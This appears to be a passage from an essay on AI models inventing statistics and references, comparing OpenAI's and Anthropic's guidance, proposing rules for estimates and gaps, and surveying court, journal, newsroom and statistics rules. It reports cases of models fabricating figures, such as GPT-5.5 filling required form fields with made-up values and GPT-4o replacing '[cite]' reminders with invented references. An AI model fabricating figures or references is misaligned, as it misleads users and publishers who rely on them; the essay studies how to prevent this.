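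One of OpenAI's examples fits its rule for numbers badly. In the example, a model asked for Paraguay's population should search the web and answer "approximately 6,972,807", a figure from the website Worldometer based on United Nations data. OpenAI marks 6,109,644, from the 2022 national census, as a bad answer because the model's knowledge is probably out of date. But the first figure is 14% higher, and the population would have had to grow by more than 4% a year to reach it by January 2025, which is implausible. Most of the gap must come from how the two sources arrived at their figures. A better answer would be "between 6 and 7 million", with both sources and a note that they disagree.

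OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This puts abstaining above any wrong answer, whereas the usual tests score both at zero. But the ranking has no weights, so it does not set how sure a model must be before it answers. It also has no place for a figure that is slightly off, as good estimates usually are.

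By default, models should express uncertainty with phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" rather than with percentages or confidence intervals. A model may write "100-150 species" but would not normally add that it is 90% sure. This rule is defensible, given how often models' 90% ranges miss the true value, but the reader has to guess whether "I think" means 55% or 95%.

The most useful instruction for figures that nobody requested is to leave out any uncertain detail the response does not need. A model writing a newsletter article about a town's job market could then omit the unemployment rate instead of guessing it.

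Another example is the MD5 hash, a 32-character code that a program calculates from a piece of text. If a model has not memorised the code for a word, it should recommend a tool that can calculate it. A wrong code is a violation even if the model begins with "I believe". Hedging does not make an invented reference acceptable either, because an approximate DOI does not lead to the source, whereas an approximate population can still be useful.

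The rule for numbers is a "guideline", the weakest level of authority in the Spec, so context can override it without anyone saying so. The instruction to avoid factual errors is one level higher, and a user has to override it explicitly. The difference matters for forms, because OpenAI also tells models, at the guideline level, to follow a required format exactly when a program will read the output. If a form has a compulsory number field and no number is available, the instruction to avoid errors should take priority and the model should report the gap. In Usman's test, however, GPT-5.5 made something up in every form that required an answer.

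In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has" and to be sceptical of content from unreliable websites, but includes no separate rule for numbers. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's Model Spec, which he describes as a set of principles and rules of action. A rule against invented figures such as "127 species" is easier to test, but a general commitment to calibration also covers cases no rule anticipated, such as an invented percentage in a chart label.

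Neither document guarantees how a model will actually answer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The example about extinct animals has the same weakness, since few people would defend the answer "127". It is harder to say what a model should do when a user needs a number that nobody has measured but that can be reasonably estimated.

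### Five rules tested on one question

Suppose a user writing a report asks what share of a country's small firms, those with fewer than 50 employees, use AI. The country and its figures are made up. In 2025 the statistical office surveyed 400 firms with 10 to 49 employees and found that 73 used AI. It did not survey firms with one to nine employees, which make up 90% of small firms. The EU's annual survey of technology use in businesses has a similar gap, since it normally covers only firms with at least ten employees.

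A bad answer would be:

> According to the National Statistics Office's 2025 Digital Business Report, 23.7% of small firms use AI.

The model has invented both the report and the figure. The following rules would prevent this:

1. Name who measured the figure and where the model found it, or say where the model searched without success.
2. Call an estimate an estimate, and show its inputs, assumptions and steps.
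3. Give a range where possible, and no more digits than the evidence supports.
4. Never attach a reference that the model has not opened during the task.
5. Leave a visible gap in a draft where a figure is missing, and state what is missing.

A good answer would be:

> I searched the statistical office's website and found no figure for all small firms. Its 2025 survey (linked) found that about 18% of firms with 10 to 49 employees used AI. The survey did not cover smaller firms, which are 90% of the total. My rough estimate for all small firms is 6–22%, assuming that the smallest firms use AI at between a third of the others' rate and the same rate. In your draft, I wrote "[FIGURE MISSING: AI use among firms with 1–9 employees]".

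The answer states where the model searched so that the user can look elsewhere for a figure that may still exist. The first rule also requires identifying who did the measuring, because a page from StateGlobe would satisfy a rule that required only a link.

The estimate uses a simple formula:

share of all small firms = s × (0.1 + 0.9k)

Here s is the share of firms with 10 to 49 employees that use AI, and k is the share of the smallest firms that use it, divided by s. If s is 18% and k is between one third and 1, the result is between about 7% and 18%. The range for k is the model's assumption, so a reader who has better information can change it. If k is one half, the result is about 10%.

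The survey result also has a margin of error. Dividing 73 by 400 gives 18.25%, but if the office chose the firms at random, the 95% margin is about 3.8 percentage points either way. The true share could easily be anywhere from 14% to 22%, so the decimals are meaningless. Allowing for this margin widens the estimate for all small firms to 6–22%. The user may want a narrower range, but that would need evidence nobody has collected.

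Software can enforce the rule against citing unopened sources without relying on the model's judgement. The program that runs the model keeps a record of the pages it fetched and could delete any link not in that record. To catch misattributed figures as well, it would have to save the sentence or table cell containing each number. It could also copy the title and authors from the page, which would have prevented the false title in the *Concord* footnote.

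A visible gap is useful only if the next model to edit the text leaves it alone. In Hancock's declaration, GPT-4o replaced his "[cite]" reminders with invented references. Under OpenAI's Spec, a model editing a text should change only what the user asked it to change, so a model asked to improve the prose should keep the brackets. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already marks gaps in its tables by printing a colon where a figure is not available. A form could offer separate codes for "not found" and "not measured", because another search might fill only the first kind of gap.

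### What stricter rules would cost

A rule of "no source, no number" would be simpler to enforce, but it would forbid estimates as well as invented figures. An official deciding whether to fund AI training for small firms could use the 6–22% range, because it suggests that most of them do not yet use AI. Without it, the official would probably guess, with less information and no record of the assumptions.

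OpenAI also treats too much caution as a fault. If a user asks why one company wants to buy another and neither has given a reason, a model should report the likely reasons and say they are unconfirmed, rather than dismiss the question as speculation.

Constant hedging causes a similar problem. Suppose a model supplies ten figures, eight from official tables and two that it estimated. If it adds "please verify" to all ten, the reader cannot tell which two most need checking. The model should give sources for the eight and mark only the two as estimates. A developer can test whether hedges help readers identify less reliable figures by comparing how often hedged and unhedged figures are right. If the rates are equal, the hedges don't help.

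Commercial pressure is harder to answer, because users may prefer a chatbot that always supplies a number. A developer that trains its model to leave gaps rather than guess could lose customers to one that does not, especially if the usual tests also reward guessing. But some customers want sources. In November 2026, according to Releasebot, OpenAI introduced versions of its models for health care that can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and return findings with citations. For a hospital, a false figure is usually worse than a missing one, though that may not be true for someone settling a casual argument.

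### How an estimate loses its label

The most difficult objection is that even if a model follows every rule, its careful label often disappears when someone copies the figure. Suppose the user writes that "an estimated 6–22% of small firms use AI". This keeps the label, but readers will assume that the user or some research body made the estimate. A colleague shortens it on a slide to "up to 22%". A journalist then reports that "22% of small firms use AI". Each change is ordinary editing, but the top of a guessed range is now reported as a measurement.

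An approved example in OpenAI's Spec has the same problem. A user asks for made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the model writes a sentence that begins "According to the Ministry of Finance" and gives an unemployment rate of 2.3%. OpenAI reasons that this is not lying, because the user does not expect the truth. Anthropic's constitution makes a similar exception for statements that both sides understand are not sincere. The exception is reasonable for the user, but anyone who later sees only the sentence will find a false statistic credited to a ministry. The model could name an obviously fictional ministry without weakening the joke much.

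Careful wording can help an estimate keep its caveats when it is copied. "Somewhere between one firm in 20 and one in five" is harder to mistake for a measurement than a single figure such as "14%". Putting the assumption in the same sentence as the number also helps, because a warning at the end of an answer is the first thing users leave out. An editor can still cut the range or the assumption to shorten the sentence.

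Machine-readable provenance, a record that software attaches to a figure and can later read, might help more. For the 18% figure, the record would include the statistical office, the survey, the year and the size of the firms. For the 6–22% range, it would include the word "estimate", the formula, the assumptions and the model's name. A word processor could keep the record when someone copies the figure, and warn a writer who deletes the word "estimated".

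Parts of such a system exist. Eurostat adds letters to its figures, such as "e" for estimated and "u" for low reliability. Companies listed in the United States file their accounts in Inline XBRL, a format that tags each number with what it measures, the unit and the period. C2PA, a technical standard backed by Adobe, Microsoft and other companies, attaches a signed history to images and other files. However, all of this information is lost when someone retypes a number or pastes it as plain text.

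A model that can invent a reference can also invent a provenance record, so the software around the model would have to write the record from its own log of pages and calculations. A digital signature proves who issued a record but not that the figure is correct, so Yesilyurt could have signed all of StateGlobe's statistics.

Provenance records may therefore be most useful for finding figures that lack them. If statistical offices, journals and large publishers routinely attached records, an editor's software could list all the numbers in a draft that have no record. The editor could then concentrate on those numbers, since a full check takes many hours. This would require wide adoption, because at present the list would also include nearly every genuine figure.

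### Existing rules for people and institutions

Most institutions make the person who submits or publishes a document responsible for checking it. The table compares the main rules, and its last column shows whether each one applies to numbers.

| Rule | Who must check | Penalty | Numbers or references? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court rule on filings (Rule 11) | Whoever signs the filing | Fines and other sanctions | Both |
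| Proposed US evidence rule on machine output (Rule 707) | The party offering the evidence, then the judge | Exclusion of the evidence | Mainly findings, including numbers |
| arXiv's policy on unchecked model output | Authors | One-year ban | Both in principle |
| ACL 2026, a language-technology conference | Authors, then the organisers | Rejection of the paper | References |
| Medical journal editors' recommendations | Authors | Rejection, correction or retraction, as each journal decides | Both |
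| Associated Press guidance on AI | Journalists and editors | Internal discipline | Both |
| Wikipedia's policy on verifiability | The editor who adds the claim | Removal of the text, or a block for repeated abuse | Both |
| UK Code of Practice for Statistics | The body that produces the statistics | Public criticism or loss of accreditation | Numbers |
| Consultancy contracts | The firm, then the client | A refund, if the contract allows one | Depends on the contract |

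#### Courts

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that its factual claims have support or are likely to have it after further investigation. An invented damages figure could therefore break the rule as clearly as an invented case, though judges have mostly punished lawyers for invented citations.

Some judges have added orders about AI. One of the first came from Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, who in 2023 required lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Lawyers can check cases in those sources, but not investment returns or medical costs. The Fifth Circuit considered a similar requirement for its appeals and dropped it in 2024. One argument against such orders is that existing rules make lawyers responsible for what they sign.

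The proposed Rule 707, which the federal judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would deal with numbers more directly. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, if a person giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. The party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the machine applied those methods reliably to the facts. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

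Anyone who offered one of the Copilot totals from *Weber* in federal court without an expert would have trouble meeting this standard, because nobody could explain how Copilot had reached it. The proposal would not have covered *Weber* itself, which was in a state court and in which an expert presented the calculation. A federal court would judge such an expert under the existing Rule 702, but the judge would have to find out that the expert had used a chatbot. A duty to disclose AI-generated evidence, like the one Schopf imposed, partly solves this problem.

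#### Scholarly publishing

arXiv threatens authors with a one-year ban if they submit unchecked model output, including invented sources, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The policy could cover an invented percentage, but a moderator would have to prove that nobody had checked it. A nonexistent article is much easier to prove.

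Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found references to nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers during a last check before publication. The reviewers had evidently missed these references. The organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers without further review. A mistaken rejection can harm a career, and Badalova and Mayr say that the output of current tools should not count as a final decision.

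The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors holds authors responsible for everything in a manuscript, including material they produced with AI. That covers every number, but most journals have no routine for tracing them. Topaz and his colleagues, who audited biomedical papers, recommend four further steps, which The Decoder lists:

- automated checks of references before peer review
- information about a paper's integrity in article databases
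- screening of papers that journals have already published
- a separate category for invented references in databases of research misconduct

Three of the four deal only with references. The fourth, the information in article databases, could also record whether a journal has traced a paper's main figures to their data, though that would take far more work than looking up titles.

Penalties for invented references can also lead authors to fix the reference but keep the unsupported figure. An author who learns that a reference does not exist can delete it, or replace it with a real article on the same subject that does not contain the figure. An automatic reference check would accept the replacement, even though the figure is now misattributed. When journals find an invented reference, they should therefore ask what evidence supports the sentence, not just request a new footnote.

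#### Newsrooms and Wikipedia

In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as "unvetted source material". Under this rule, a reporter who gets a percentage from a chatbot has to confirm it elsewhere. Employers decide the penalties. *Berlingske* suspended a journalist and Ars Technica dismissed a reporter, both over invented quotations rather than figures.

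Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires an editor who adds or restores a claim to supply a source, and other editors may remove a figure that lacks one. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have also been able to quickly delete pages that show clear signs of unreviewed model output, such as references that do not exist. The verifiability policy requires a reliable published source, but it does not require editors to trace a figure to its first measurement. The false date for the Casio watch met that standard after the BBC published it.

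#### Official statistics and consultants

Codes for official statistics come closest to a rule on provenance. The UK's code requires producers to explain where their data come from, how they calculated the results and how uncertain the results are. An invented figure is hard to conceal if producers follow the code. The Office for Statistics Regulation checks compliance and cannot fine anyone, but it can publicly criticise a department and withdraw the accreditation of its statistics.

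These duties are weaker for figures published outside a statistical office. The MAHA report, for example, was a commission's policy document rather than a statistical release. In the United States, the Information Quality Act of 2001 lets affected people ask a federal agency to correct information it has published, including numbers. But someone has to notice the error first, and the usual remedy is only a correction.

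Clients can set stricter terms for consultants. Deloitte partially refunded the Australian government, so a penalty is possible, but a refund after publication does not recall copies already distributed. A contract could require the firm to disclose its use of AI, deliver a file with the source of every figure, and repay part of the fee for each figure it cannot trace. The file would probably matter more than the refund, because the client could check a sample before paying. Such terms would not have covered the reports that EY and KPMG published to promote their own expertise, because those had no paying client. The main consequence of an error there was embarrassment.

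### Whether the rules have reduced errors

No court, journal or newsroom appears to have counted invented figures before and after adopting a rule. Some lawyers have presumably become more careful after seeing others fined, but the recent fall in new cases in Charlotin's database is not proof of this, because AI tools were improving at the same time.

Nobody seems to have tested whether arXiv's one-year ban reduced invented references. The ban came in 2026, and Zhao and colleagues counted references only up to 2025. Researchers could repeat the count for arXiv and for an archive with no such ban. If the rate of invented references fell more on arXiv, the ban would be a likely reason, provided the two archives had similar trends beforehand and made no other changes.

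A check before publication can help even if it deters nobody. When the ACL organisers removed a paper or corrected its references, fewer invented references reached the public record. This is the best reason to prefer routine checks to severe punishments, which affect only those who get caught.

There is better evidence that instructions to models work. In the marketplace's test, models filled in far fewer missing fields when told to leave them empty, though this may be harder to achieve in a long report or a court filing.

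### Developers or publishers

Researchers disagree about who should act first. Kalai and colleagues argue against tests that reward guessing, and Ackermann and Emanuilov argue for an external checker. Both approaches would leave most of the work to developers and test designers. Topaz instead proposes steps for journals and the organisations that run research databases.

The case for holding developers responsible is that changing one model can prevent errors for everyone who uses it, whereas each publisher has to find its own mistakes. Developers also control the log of opened pages and the signals inside the model, which users cannot see. They sell a product that produces guesses in the same tone as facts, so it seems unfair to blame only the person who believed a guess.

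Developers can reply that they do not know what a user will do with an answer. The same invented statistic is harmless in a satire but harmful in a government report. OpenAI's Spec likewise leaves a business that builds on OpenAI's models responsible for deception. The business can instruct a model to mislead users about which model it is, and the model should comply "without trying to police the truth", but OpenAI adds that using the output to mislead others may break its usage policies.

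US law has so far given developers some protection. In 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after Mark Walters, a radio host, sued over ChatGPT's false statement that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that its answers could be wrong. But the journalist who received the statement neither believed nor published it, so a case in which a reader relied on a false figure could end differently. The trial court's decision also does not bind courts elsewhere.

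Publishers have the stronger duty for the final document, because only they see all of it. A developer cannot prevent a consultant from changing "merchants" to "loyalty programmes" or a journalist from dropping the lower end of a range. Publishers can also leave a figure out, which solves the problem completely and usually sacrifices little. Their best objection is that checking hundreds of numbers takes too much work, but a publisher that cannot check 200 figures can print only the 20 it can check.

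Developers should still have to do what publishers cannot do for them, such as blocking references the model has not opened, letting every form accept a missing value, and recording how the model obtained each figure. A developer that advertises a research tool as producing sourced reports should also bear some of the cost when the sources do not exist.

A rule that every published figure must be traceable would be easier for publishers to enforce than one that covers only AI-generated figures, because most of the people in the known cases never confirmed that they had used AI. An editor can apply the traceability rule without running a detector or questioning the author about chatbots, and it also catches statistics that people make up themselves.
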